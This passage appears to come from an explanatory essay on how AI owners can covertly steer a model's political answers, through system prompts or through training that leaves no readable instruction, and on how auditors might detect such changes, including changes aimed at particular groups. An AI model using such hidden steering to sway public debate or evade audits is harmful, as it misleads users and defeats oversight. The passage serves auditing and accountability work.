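Matthews is more hopeful because Grok often contradicts its owner's politics despite these efforts. A model learns from a huge amount of text, and an instruction that conflicts with much of it may produce strange results that users notice, as in May 2025. But we only know about the cases that people caught, so such changes may be harder to detect than those cases suggest. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that an owner could also influence public debate by choosing which positions a model will argue for, even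 if everyone had equal access to it.

Publishing the system prompt helps, but owners can also change a model's answers through training, which leaves no readable instruction. Auditors can test the model's answers instead. *Don't Change My View* (2025), a paper on auditing models for ideological bias, uses the prompt xAI deployed with Grok 4 as the neutral baseline for an experiment with altered prompts. An auditor who asks the same questions every day could detect a change that affects everyone. To detect a change aimed at a particular group, the auditor would need to see the answers the model gives people in that group.
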